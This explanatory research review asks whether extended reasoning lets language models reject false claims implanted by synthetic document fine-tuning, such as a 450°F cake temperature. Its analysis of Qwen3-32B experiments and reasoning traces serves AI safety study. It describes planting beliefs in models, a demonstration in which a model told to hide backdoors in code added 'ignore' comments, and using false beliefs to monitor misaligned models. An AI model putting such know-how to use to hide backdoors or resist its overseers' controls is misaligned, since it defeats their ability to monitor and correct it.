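# Whether extended reasoning lets language models detect and reject implanted falsehoods

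## Implanted claims and what reasoning would have to do to reject them

A large language model learns most of its facts from text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it predicts the next word across an enormous collection of web pages and books. Facts that recur there, such as the usual oven temperature for a cake (about 350°F), shape its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Later training can add other claims, true or false. An implanted claim, as the term is used here, is a false claim that someone has deliberately trained or edited a model to treat as true. The reference fact is the true fact that the implanted claim has to displace.

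The usual example in this research is a model trained to treat 450°F as the correct temperature for baking cakes. Very little else the model has learned about baking fits that number. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at length, and it seems natural to expect that such a model would detect the conflict and return to 350°F. Self-correction means that the model rejects an implanted claim through its own reasoning, without new outside evidence.

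*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, by Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), describes four uses for deliberately teaching a model something false, all in AI safety. First, researchers who build misaligned models to study them need those models to hold particular beliefs about their situation. Second, if false information about a dangerous topic replaces correct information, a person who gets past the model's refusals receives instructions that do not work. Third, a false belief can serve as bait. In one demonstration, the team taught a model that human reviewers always skip code under an "ignore" comment. When instructed to hide backdoors in its code, the model sometimes wrote such comments, which in principle would show an inspector where to look. Fourth, a misaligned model with mistaken beliefs about a laboratory's security would be easier to monitor.

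Self-correction threatens most of these uses. Wang and colleagues warn that a deployed agent might come across information that points to the truth, reason about it and stop believing the inserted fact. That would be a failure for a developer who has overwritten hazardous knowledge, but the same ability would help ordinary users. False claims also get into training data by accident or through sabotage, and a model that cannot reject them through reasoning will carry them into its recipes, code and advice.

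### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

The easiest way to make a model go along with a falsehood is to state it in the prompt. Mechanistic editing instead changes selected weights directly, so that the model links a subject (the right temperature for a cake) to a new object (450°F instead of 350°F) without training on any documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model further on many machine-generated documents, all written as if the implanted claim were true. SDF produced the most durable beliefs of the three, and the team used it for their experiment on longer reasoning.

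The work begins with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. In the world of the cake claim, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. The universe context can settle questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether the year would have a different length if gravity fell off with the cube of distance instead of the square. It also provides supporting evidence for the claim. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously place their orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios, the context includes a fictitious discoverer, brain scans that explain the effect, and an analysis of 14 million trades. Wang and colleagues write a second context for the reference fact, because the later tests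 need both.

From the universe context a language model draws up a list of key facts, and for each key fact it works through four stages:

1. It lists types of document in which the fact might naturally turn up, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
2. It turns each type into more specific ideas. For the cake claim, one such idea might be a handout for first-year students at a cookery school.
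3. It writes several full documents for each idea.
4. It criticises each document and rewrites it, to make it more realistic and to bring it into line with the universe context.

Wang and colleagues first reported that revision, the fourth stage, greatly strengthened the implanted belief. In June 2025 they added a correction saying that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so the drafts sometimes contradicted the claim. Once they fixed the bug, the benefit of revision was more modest. This shows how much the method depends on consistency. A good SDF corpus never mentions that cakes bake at 350°F, so any contradiction the model later finds has to come from what it learned before training on the corpus.

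Slocum and colleagues then train an instruction-following model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents, using the same next-word objective as in pretraining. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Every synthetic document opens with a fixed tag, and the training ignores errors in predicting the tag itself. The model therefore learns to write about 450°F ovens when it sees the tag and is less likely to raise the subject elsewhere. Without the tag and the web text, it brought up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a full set contains about 20 million. Generating a set cost roughly 80 dollars per claim with the generator model they used most. In most of their experiments, they implanted one claim at a time into Llama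 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

Other researchers have used the same method with different amounts of data. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 25 models, each trained on a single fact with 10,000 documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) teaches a model that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the way its work is scored) is compatible with good behaviour. It uses about 56,000 documents and keeps the tag and the equal mix of synthetic and ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues found that belief typically appears between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so all these corpora are large enough in principle, though less believable claims need more documents.

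### Four plausibility categories

The effect of implanting a claim depends heavily on how believable it was to the model beforehand. Slocum and colleagues sort their claims into four plausibility categories. The model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, separates the first two.

| Category | Example of an implanted claim | What the model already holds against it |
|---|---|---|
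| After knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing direct, since the event is later than the training text |
| Before knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event, but no general knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that tells against the claim on inspection |
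| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The cake claim belongs to the egregious category, which has nine of the 24 claims in the main experiments; the other three categories have five each. The categories are based on rules of thumb about how hard a claim is to implant, and the egregious group is especially varied. The claim that 2+2 gives different results in different places contradicts much more of what a model knows than the claim about programmers and their "ignore" comments does.

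The categories matter for self-correction because they determine how much relevant knowledge a model can reason from. A model has no knowledge of events after its training cutoff, so it cannot work out the truth about them by reasoning. It may even favor the false version before any training on it, because Slocum and colleagues chose surprising true events for that category, and the unmodified model often rated the false version as more likely. In contrast, a model implanted with an egregious claim was trained on an enormous amount of text that contradicts it, so if reasoning can correct any implanted claims, it should correct these.

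### Reasoning models and the belief rate

A reasoning model is trained to write out a chain of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before its answer. The trace's length in tokens is the usual measure of inference-time compute, the computation that a model spends while answering. When a model gives an oven temperature for a cake at once, whatever it knows about cakes has to influence the answer within the few steps that produce the digits. A reasoning model can first write that packet mixes usually give 350°F, and that sentence becomes part of the input for everything after it. A longer trace gives the model more chances to recall a fact that conflicts with the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues worried that a model that has learned a fact only superficially might abandon it when it has time to think carefully. They tested this on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters,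 with traces of up to 1,200 tokens.

A second language model grades the answers. In the Open-Ended Belief test, this judge receives an open question about the topic, the model's answer, and descriptions of the real world and the world in which the implanted claim is true, under the neutral labels "phenomenon 1" and "phenomenon 2". It classifies the answer as fitting one description, fitting the other, or ambiguous. The belief rate is the share of graded answers that fit the implanted claim.

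Studies treat ambiguous answers differently, and Slocum and colleagues discard them. This can hide partial self-correction, a likely first result of longer reasoning, in which the model begins to doubt the implanted claim and mixes it with the reference fact. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 answers fit the implanted claim, 20 fit the reference fact and 20 are unclear. Discarding the unclear answers gives a belief rate of 60 out of 80, or 75%. If longer reasoning turns 20 of the 60 confident 450°F answers into hedged ones, the rate falls only to 40 out of 60, or 67%. Counted over all 100 answers, it would fall from 60% to 40%.

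The form of the question matters too. In the test that Wang and colleagues consider their most demanding, the model sees both universe contexts and must choose which is more likely to be true. Slocum and colleagues call this test Context Comparison. The prompt already includes the reference fact, so the model has to weigh it but does not have to think of it.

"Belief" is shorthand here. Wang and colleagues define it loosely as behaving consistently with a fact in a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that SDF doesn't directly show researchers whether the model believes the claim. They still have to check after training, with the same imperfect tests they would use on any other model, and the answers might come from role-play or depend on the context. A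 high belief rate on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about another kind.

### The four steps of self-correction

A user asks a reasoning model with the 450°F claim in its weights how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake. Four things have to happen for the model to answer 350°F.

The model has to recall something that conflicts with the claim, such as the directions on a packet mix or the fact that a sweet batter in a very hot oven burns on the outside before the middle has set. It can do this only if the knowledge survived the training. Even then, the model can reason for a thousand tokens about the fine crust that high heat produces without recalling anything that conflicts with the claim.

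Next, the model has to detect the conflict. A reasoning trace can contain two incompatible statements a few sentences apart without any sentence that connects them. The conflict is also easy to explain away. Because the implanted claim is about what professional bakers do, a model can treat 350°F as a habit of home cooks and keep both claims.

Once the conflict is explicit, the model has to decide which temperature to trust. This is difficult because neither is labeled with its origin. The support for 350°F comes from many scattered pretraining sources, while the support for 450°F comes from recent, very consistent documents that include their own explanations. If the model judges by coherence alone, it may well favor the implanted claim.

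Last, the model's answer has to reflect its decision about the claim. The "ignore" comment experiment gives a reason not to assume it will. When Wang and colleagues showed their model both versions of that claim side by side, it nearly always recognised the false one, yet it still used "ignore" comments when it wrote code. Those were separate conversations, so the experiment does not show a decision getting lost within a single trace, but it does show that a model can identify a claim as false in one setting and act on it in another.

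Experiments tend to address only some of these steps. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to recall relevant facts. Warning the model that its recent training contained something false largely removes the need for it to notice a problem on its own. Researchers can also examine the network's internals for signs that it still distinguishes implanted claims from genuine facts, which is evidence about whether the model has anything left to recall or to base a decision on. The belief rate measures only the final outcome, so when it stays high, it doesn't show which step failed. Reasoning traces can help identify that step, to the extent that they reflect how the model actually produced the answer.

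### An example in odds

Some more invented numbers show why so much depends on recall. Say that after SDF the claim about 450°F stands at 9 to 1 in favour, a probability of 90%. The model now recalls something that tells against the claim, and this recollection is three times as likely in a world where cakes bake at 350°F as in a world where they bake at 450°F. By Bayes' rule, it divides the odds by 3. Three independent recollections of this strength give

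9 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3,

or odds of 1 to 3. The claim has dropped to a probability of 25%, and a model that reasoned this way would answer 350°F.

But SDF may have changed more than the temperature. Perhaps the model now "remembers" that baking textbooks give 450°F, and that high heat makes a batter rise quickly and evenly. Each such recollection supports the claim and multiplies the odds by 3 where it used to divide them. Two of them are enough to give

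9 × 3 × 3 = 81,

or 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. The model has thought about the matter and become more certain of a falsehood.

If a trace contains n recollections that the training left intact and m that it rewrote, the odds in favor of the claim end at 9 × 3^(m − n). The intact recollections must outnumber the rewritten ones by at least three before the claim becomes less likely than not. If a share p of all recollections is intact, each new one changes the logarithm of the odds by (1 − 2p) × log 3 on average. Longer reasoning therefore tends to help only when p is greater than one half, and below one half it tends to make the claim more likely. Even with 60% intact, it takes ten recollections on average to bring the claim down to even odds.

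The calculation describes how an ideal reasoner would combine evidence, and a language model need not follow it. It also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is doubtful for the rewritten recollections. All 40,000 documents derive from one universe context, and a reasoner that knew this would count them as a single piece of evidence. The model has no obvious way to know it, and the figure of 81 to 1 results from counting each repetition as new evidence.

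The effects of SDF seem to extend well beyond the implanted claim. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model with the cake claim to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, it reasoned from ovens running at 450°F. In a variant of the method, they trained on made-up chats instead of documents, and one chat cites a real textbook, *Professional Baking*, among its authorities for 450°F. This targets the kind of memory that might have helped the model reject the claim. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to test for such wider effects, such as whether training on the discovery of a new planet also makes the model expect new astronomy textbooks.

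A model may draw consequences from an implanted claim without losing the evidence against it. For example, it could budget for 450°F ovens while its weights still hold what it learned about packet mixes, even if it doesn't use that knowledge. If the knowledge survives and the later steps work, the belief rate should fall as the reasoning gets longer. If the training rewrote most of the neighbouring knowledge, the rate should hold steady or climb. A steady rate is the hardest result to interpret, because it would also occur if the model kept the old knowledge but never brought it up, or brought it up and explained it away.

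## Experiments that made a model think longer

Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They then made it reason for longer and longer before answering, and measured how often it still gave the false answer.

They used six of their 24 claims, two from each of three plausibility categories:

- Egregious: the 450°F cake and the "ignore" comments in code.
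- Subtle: the Roman concrete that absorbs methane, and the claim that the bedrock under Antarctica would spring back by 15 metres a year after the ice sheet collapsed, cutting the rise in sea level from 58 metres to 38.
- Before knowledge cutoff: a unanimous vote by a US drug advisory committee in November 2022 for Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, and a vote by Kansans in August 2022 to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. (Kansans in fact voted to keep them.)

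The team left out claims about events after the cutoff. Of the six claims it kept, the one about cakes is a good test of self-correction because the model can work out the truth about cakes in many separate ways. It can recall little about the Kansas vote except reports of the vote itself.

The questions were open-ended, and a judge model sorted the answers as in the team's other tests. In every condition, the prompt also told Qwen to think critically about the question, about how reliable its knowledge was, and about possible contradictions with other facts it knew. This made self-correction easier, since Qwen didn't have to start looking for contradictions unprompted. Because the instruction was the same at every length, any effect it had should show up in all the belief rates and not in the difference between short and long traces.

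### Four ways to add reasoning

In three of the four methods, the prompt simply asks the model to think more. One prompt tells the model to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps before it responds. Another specifies the depth of analysis and encourages longer, more rigorous thinking from first principles. The third, a time simulation, asks the model to think out loud for a stated period, from five seconds to a full working day.

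A language model has no clock, so the meaning of "a working day" depends on how the model interprets the phrase. The longest traces in the experiment were 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, which a person could read aloud in about six minutes.

Budget forcing, which the team took from Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), sets the exact number of tokens in a model's reasoning trace. A reasoning model normally ends its trace by producing a special end-of-thinking token, and then writes its answer. Software picks each token using probabilities the model assigns, so the researchers can lengthen a trace by blocking the end-of-thinking token until the trace reaches the budget. The model then has to write something else. To shorten a trace, they cut it off at the budget, and the model answers from what it has written so far.

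The prompts change what the model thinks about as well as how long it thinks. If belief had fallen only under the depth instructions, the phrase "first principles" might have caused the drop, regardless of length. Budget forcing keeps the wording fixed, but it produces unnatural traces by cutting some off mid-argument and extending others after the model had finished. Because the methods have different weaknesses, agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one result alone.

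### More tokens, same belief

Slocum and colleagues found a negligible relationship between the amount of reasoning and belief in the implanted claims, and none of the four methods consistently reduced that belief. In a transcript the team published with its summary of the work, Qwen still gives 450°F as the standard temperature after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Models rarely switched between accepting and rejecting a claim within a single reasoning trace.

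The result held in each of the three plausibility categories. This matters most for the egregious claims, because the average could have stayed flat if beliefs about Kansas and the drug committee held firm while belief in the cake claim fell sharply.

The team also repeated the experiment with Context Comparison, where the prompt supplies both universe contexts and the model can spend all its tokens weighing them. Extra reasoning was still largely ineffective at reducing belief in the false one. So the lack of improvement on open questions can't be due only to Qwen failing to generate the alternative. It also has trouble choosing between the two accounts when it has both. The experiment doesn't show whether the model weighs the evidence badly or whether its evidence now favors the false account, as in the odds example where rewritten memories outnumber intact ones.

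### The level of belief and its slope

"Robust to more reasoning" can describe two very different beliefs. As a rough model, write the belief rate after t reasoning tokens as

B(t) = a + b × t,

where a is the level, the belief rate with no reasoning at all, and b is the slope, the change with each further token. The experiment was about b. One claim might start at 95% and end at 95%, and another might start at 40% and end at 40%. Both have a slope of zero, but the model gives the second claim in fewer than half of its graded answers. A flat line for the egregious claims therefore doesn't mean that Qwen held them as firmly as the others.

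A weakly held claim can survive long reasoning because a belief rate is an average over many questions and many attempts at each. Suppose a model answers 450°F in six attempts out of ten and 350°F in the other four, depending on the wording of the question and on chance. If the model then defends whichever temperature it began with in each trace, the rate stays at 60% however long it reasons, and its answers remain inconsistent.

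Averages can also hide changes in individual claims. If the result for one claim fell by 30 points while the results for the other five each rose by six, the mean would stay the same. The separate results by category reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because the results for the two claims in each category could change in opposite directions.

How much does a flat line rule out? The odds model gives some idea, if one assumes that the share of false answers follows the odds. Take a claim at 9 to 1, or 90%, and suppose that 60% of the model's relevant recollections are intact. If a trace of 1,200 tokens contains twelve such recollections, the intact ones outnumber the rewritten ones by 2.4 on average, which gives

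9 / 3^2.4 ≈ 0.64,

or a probability of about 39%. Nobody would miss a fall from 90% to 39%. But if the same trace contains only two relevant recollections, and the rest is restatement and talk about crusts, the average surplus is 0.4 and the probability falls to about 85%. With six claims, a drop of five points is easy to lose in the noise. The experiment makes the first case unlikely and leaves the second open. It varied the number of tokens, and a model can produce a great many tokens without remembering anything new.

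### Larger models, with reasoning on and off

Slocum and colleagues tested whether more capable models recognize false claims that smaller ones don't. They implanted six claims, again two from each of the same categories, in models from four open families: Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The team tested Qwen 3 with its optional reasoning mode both on and off.

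Belief in the implanted claims was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. It was roughly flat across model sizes on open questions, partly because it was already near its maximum. It rose with size on Context Comparison and on a multiple-choice test with one true and one false option. The team guesses that larger models generalise better from a small amount of further training.

The trend with model size is hard to interpret. A larger model probably knows more about baking, which should help it resist the claim, but it also learns more from the same 40,000 documents, which should help the claim take hold. The experiment measures only the combined effect, so larger models could be better at self-correction while stronger implanting masks the improvement.

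The comparison between model families offers weak evidence that reasoning did not help Qwen 3 reject false claims. Llama 3 70B, on which the team had developed its method, showed the highest belief. Gemma and Qwen 3 *without* reasoning scored about 20% lower on multiple choice and Context Comparison. If reasoning had helped Qwen 3 reject false claims, one would expect the lower scores with reasoning on. The evidence is weak because the comparison is with another family and the remark concerns only two of the three tests.

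The most capable models in the study were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. The team couldn't train them on raw documents, as in pretraining, so it used synthetic chats between a user and an assistant that reinforced the false claims. All the models in the series showed strong belief in the claims, and the largest, GPT-4.1 itself, showed the strongest. These models don't write a separate reasoning trace before they answer, so their results are evidence about size and general ability, not thinking time. It is also risky to compare their scores with those of the open models, which were trained on documents instead of chats.

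Slocum and colleagues suggest that greater ability might not make a model less likely to believe an implanted claim because, by default, models don't question their beliefs when answering a query. The instructions in the thinking experiment were meant to overcome this default. They may not have been enough, since the team also suspects that training for reasoning gives models little incentive to criticise what they already believe.

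### How far 1,200 tokens goes

The team stopped at 1,200 tokens because, beyond that point, Qwen3-32B repeated earlier statements until it ran out of tokens. This was a sensible place to stop, but it limits the conclusion. Qwen may have had relevant knowledge that it didn't use under those prompts, and a model that searched its knowledge more effectively might have used tokens 1,200 to 10,000 to check the claim against the chemistry of sugar or the design of domestic ovens. The experiment shows that more of Qwen3-32B's usual reasoning doesn't correct the claims, but it doesn't test whether longer and more varied reasoning would.

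These results also come from only one reasoning model, six claims and one form of training. The LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights that carries the implanted claim, is active at every token of the trace. When Qwen generates a check on whether 450°F is too hot, the adapter influences the result just as it influenced the first mention of 450°F. Training that updates all of the model's weights could leave more of the old knowledge accessible or destroy more of it, and we can't safely infer which from the adapter results.

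Discarding the ambiguous answers leaves another gap, because the judge is instructed to call an answer ambiguous if it contains substantial facts from either account or invented details that match neither. Plotting the share of ambiguous answers against trace length would show whether doubt was growing while the line stayed flat.

A limited search found no replication of the experiment on a reasoning model released in 2026. The nearest work is *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, which uses Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the model in that experiment. The paper mainly studies a technique that places a false claim in a tagged part of the prompt, but it includes 25 ordinary SDF models for comparison and measures all belief rates with reasoning switched on. Some tests ask for estimates that depend on the false claim only through several steps of inference. The SDF models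 generally did best in these tests, and they also held on to their claims more often than the prompted models when a question assumed the true fact. This supports the view that implanted claims can survive ordinary reasoning. The paper didn't vary the length of reasoning, so it doesn't show how belief changes as models reason for longer.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a 2026 forum post, reports an informal result in the opposite direction. The experimenters trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a mistaken belief, such as that a certain enzyme complex doesn't need lipoic acid. They then asked the model about the enzyme itself, and a grader scored from 1 to 10 how far it had adopted the mistake. When they told the model it was Qwen and let it answer without reasoning, the false belief was measurable by training step 500. With reasoning,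 the model took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same score.

In the same model that Slocum and colleagues used, reasoning held back a false belief for most of the training run. An obvious explanation for the difference is that these documents say outright that the belief is wrong, so a model that recalls them in its trace also recalls the correction, while an SDF corpus for the cake claim contains no correction. The evidence is also limited to a single plot, which compares reasoning with no reasoning rather than short traces with long ones.

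After 40,000 documents, Qwen may have been so far past the point where belief first appears that no amount of thinking could make a difference. It would be better to test whether belief changes with the amount of thinking in models trained on only 3,000 or 5,000 documents.

### Does longer thinking improve factual answers at all?

Longer thinking doesn't generally seem to make models more accurate about facts, so finding that it has no effect on implanted claims would be less surprising. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models factual questions to answer from memory, without search or other tools. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several small open ones, none of them from 2026. The questions came from three benchmarks: SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, which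 ask for single facts, and FRAMES, which requires combining several facts.

The researchers lengthened the reasoning with whatever control each model offered, such as an effort setting or a limit on thinking tokens. For the Qwen3 models and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, they used a form of budget forcing, adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise have stopped reasoning. They told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say that they didn't know. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions under that prompt, so the researchers gave them a prompt without that instruction. A grader marked each response correct, incorrect or not attempted.

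Accuracy barely changed for most models. The reasoning of o4-mini grew more than eightfold, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three benchmarks. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, and nothing more at high effort. The exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models, which improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to the smallest budgets, which often stopped Gemini before it had finished reasoning. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens did not improve SimpleQA accuracy further.

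The number of wrong answers changed much more, and not in the same direction for every model.

| Model | Increase in reasoning | Change in wrong answers on SimpleQA (share of all questions) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | more than 8 times | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | about 300 to 3,300 tokens | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | more than 8 times | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | more than 8 times | up 9 points |
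| Grok-3 mini | higher effort setting | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | about 530 to 1,580 tokens | down more than 12 points |

Nearly all of this comes from changes in how often the models attempt an answer. When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer on SimpleQA, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini showed the opposite pattern. When more thinking removed one of its errors, the model declined to answer in 93% of cases and found the right answer in the rest.

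According to Zhao and colleagues, longer thinking mainly changes whether the model commits to an answer. A belief rate that discards unclear answers captures almost none of this change, which makes the missing ambiguous answers in the Qwen3-32B experiment look more serious. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. The same practice would suit tests of implanted claims, where the shift to look for is from a confident answer of 450°F to an uncertain one.

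Their results also suggest a control that the implanted-claim experiment lacks. Two of the 14 models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and neither showed a consistent trend in accuracy or wrong answers as budget forcing lengthened its traces. If longer thinking hardly changes Qwen3 models' answers about ordinary facts, we should expect roughly the same for implanted ones, so a lack of change is weak evidence of how deeply they were implanted. A better test would include mistakes that Qwen3-32B picked up in ordinary training. If longer reasoning corrected those but not the 450°F claim, that would be good evidence that SDF had made the claim harder to correct than an ordinary mistake. If it corrected neither, the result would mostly reflect how Qwen responds to longer reasoning, not the effect of SDF.

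### Why more thinking can entrench a wrong answer

Zhao and colleagues found a pattern in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning that they compare to confirmation bias. In one example, the model is asked when a researcher received an honor. At low effort, it considers a few possibilities and declines to answer. At high effort, it suggests "maybe in 2005", refers to a CV and a list of fellows that it cannot consult, and becomes fairly confident in 2005, which is wrong.

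They also measured where in the trace the final wrong answer first appears. On SimpleQA it moved from 45.7% of the way through at low effort to 17.2% at high effort. They conclude that wrong answers come up earlier when the model thinks for longer, but this is true only relative to the length of the trace. The average trace grew more than eightfold, so 17.2% of the longer trace is about three times as many tokens as 45.7% of the shorter one, and the model probably took longer to arrive at its wrong answer. The percentages do show that most of the additional reasoning comes after the answer has appeared. The model could use that reasoning to test the answer, but in these traces it mostly repeats the answer and invents support for it.

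An implanted claim should be even more prone to this, because a model with the cake claim was trained on 40,000 documents full of supporting details, while the model in the example had to make them up as it went along.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy stays flat. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from general knowledge. The true answer influences the trained model (if at all), the model produces the reasoning, and the reasoning produces the final answer. No stage in this chain can hold more information about the truth than the stage before it, so thinking can't add what training left out. Let m be the number of possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and let I be the information about the right one that the model contains. Then a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

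probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m.

For a birthday, m is 365. If the model has never come across the date, I is zero and the bound says that it will be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. (A blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is a loose one.)

The argument applies well to events after the training cutoff, but it does not explain the result for cakes. When the choice is between 350°F and 450°F, m is 2 and the right-hand side of the inequality becomes −I / log 2, which is never above zero, so the bound does not rule out any error rate. Information in this sense also doesn't distinguish a reliable source from one that is reliably wrong. If a model always picks the false option out of two, its answers contain full information about the true one, since anyone who knew this could reverse them.

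Zhao and colleagues accept that more thinking can help when a model has the information it needs but has failed to use it. They compare GPT-5 mini's results with and without a search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

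Whether Qwen3-32B kept its old knowledge of baking after SDF determines which of these cases the cake question resembles. If it kept that knowledge, the useful information is in its weights rather than on the web. If it didn't, Qwen is like GPT-5 mini without search, and more tokens will mostly give it more chances to defend the implanted baking temperature of 450°F.

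## What the reasoning traces show

A flat belief rate doesn't show whether Qwen3-32B never considered 350°F or considered and rejected it. To find out, Slocum and colleagues went back through the traces from their thinking experiment and looked for changes of mind.

### How often the model changed sides

If enough reasoning could lead a model to reject an implanted claim, some traces should start in line with the claim, run into a contradiction, and finish in line with the reference fact. The team counted how often this happened and how often traces went the other way, from the reference fact to the implanted claim. Both count as belief switching, which is measured by comparing the start and end of a trace. A model that starts at 450°F, considers 350°F for a paragraph and goes back to 450°F has not switched.

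Qwen rarely switched between true and false in either direction (10% or less across the claims), although the prompt explicitly encouraged it to look for contradictions. When it did switch, it typically moved from false to true on egregious claims and from true to false on more plausible ones.

On some claims, reasoning occasionally made the answers worse. A model asked about the Kansas vote might begin by recalling that voters kept abortion rights and then reason its way to the opposite conclusion. The odds model would predict a split like this, because intact recollections are more likely to outnumber rewritten ones when the subject is cakes than when it is a single vote.

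Slocum and colleagues found more switches from true to false than from false to true, the opposite of what random slips would produce. If Qwen changed sides by accident, at the same rate from either side, most switches would come from the side where more traces started. For plausible claims, which models tend to hold more firmly, that is the false side. The numbers may be small, though. If only ten traces about a claim start with the truth, a single switch gives a rate of 10%.

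### What the 10% is a share of

The figure could be a share of all traces, or only of those that started on a given side. Slocum and colleagues say they measured how often the model begins on one side and then switches to the other, which suggests a share of all traces. But they also conclude that the model rarely reverses a belief, true or false, once it settles on it early in its reasoning, which they can only support with the share of each starting group that switched.

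In a hypothetical set of 100 traces, 90 start with the implanted claim and 10 with the reference fact, and 10% of each group switch to the other.

| | 10% of the traces that start on each side | 10% of all traces |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from false to true | 9 | 10 |
| Switch from true to false | 1 | 10 |
| End on the false side | 90 − 9 + 1 = 82 | 90 − 10 + 10 = 90 |

In the right-hand column, the belief rate doesn't change even though every trace that started with the truth abandoned it. It would be inaccurate to say that these traces rarely reverse a belief.

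How much the low count tells us about commitment depends on whether "10% or less" is a share of all traces or of each starting group. A model with no tendency to stick to its opening would produce its opening and its conclusion independently. If each were false 90% of the time, 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of all traces would go from false to true, and another 9% from true to false. "10% or less" fits this model as a share of all traces, but not as a share of each starting group, because the model would abandon 90% of its true openings. For a false claim that the model gives only 60% of the time, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of all traces would switch in each direction, so a rate below 10% does point to commitment on either reading.

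On both readings the counts limit how much correction can happen within a trace. Let s be the share of traces that start false, f the fraction of those that switch to the truth, and g the fraction of true-starting traces that switch to the falsehood. The share that ends false is

s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × g,

and the net correction is the difference between the two flows, s × f − (1 − s) × g. The first flow is at most 10% of all traces, so the share on the false side can't fall by more than 10 points between the opening and the conclusion. This agrees with the flat belief rates, but it isn't independent confirmation, since both results come from the same traces.

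The formula also shows that the higher switching rate does not always determine whether the false share rises or falls. Suppose 90% of traces about a plausible claim start false, 2% of these switch to the truth, and 10% of the true-starting traces switch to the falsehood. The false share still falls slightly, from 90% to 89.2%, because so few traces start with the truth. If 60% of traces about an egregious claim start false, 10% of these switch to the truth, and 2% of the true-starting traces switch to the falsehood, the false share falls to 54.8%.

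### The trace that weighs both temperatures

In the cake transcript that Slocum and colleagues published, Qwen's reasoning mentions that 350°F is common advice but still concludes that 450°F is best.

In this trace, Qwen completes the first two of the four steps that self-correction requires: it recalls the reference fact and notices that the claim conflicts with it. It fails at the third step by accepting the claim over the fact. It carries out the fourth step correctly, giving an answer that matches its decision.

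Qwen had recalled very good evidence. The implanted claim is about the standard temperature for baking cakes, and if most people advise 350°F, then 350°F more or less *is* the standard temperature. The evidence becomes weak only if the question changes from what bakers usually do to what makes the best cake, because common advice can be wrong about that. Treating 350°F as a habit of home cooks would change the question in this way.

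Under the odds model, the decision is not necessarily irrational. A claim that starts at 9 to 1 and meets one recollection that counts against it by a factor of 3 still stands at 3 to 1, so a model that weighed the evidence properly from that starting point would also answer 450°F. It would need further recollections to reject the claim, and little prompts the model to search for them once its trace has reached a verdict.

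It would be wrong to treat one transcript as typical, because the team reports that only occasional traces, mostly long ones, contain both ideas and an explicit argument about which is correct.

 

In the other traces the failure may come earlier, at recall or at detection. Counting the traces that mention 350°F would help show which. If five in a hundred do, Qwen mostly fails to recall the reference fact, whereas if fifty do, it mostly recalls the fact and overrides it.

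### Reflection usually confirms the first answer

Reasoning models tend to stay with their first answer even when nobody has implanted a falsehood. Earlier studies disagreed about models' habit of re-examining their work, with some crediting it with keeping reasoning on track and others calling it superficial. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured the habit's effect on mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer.

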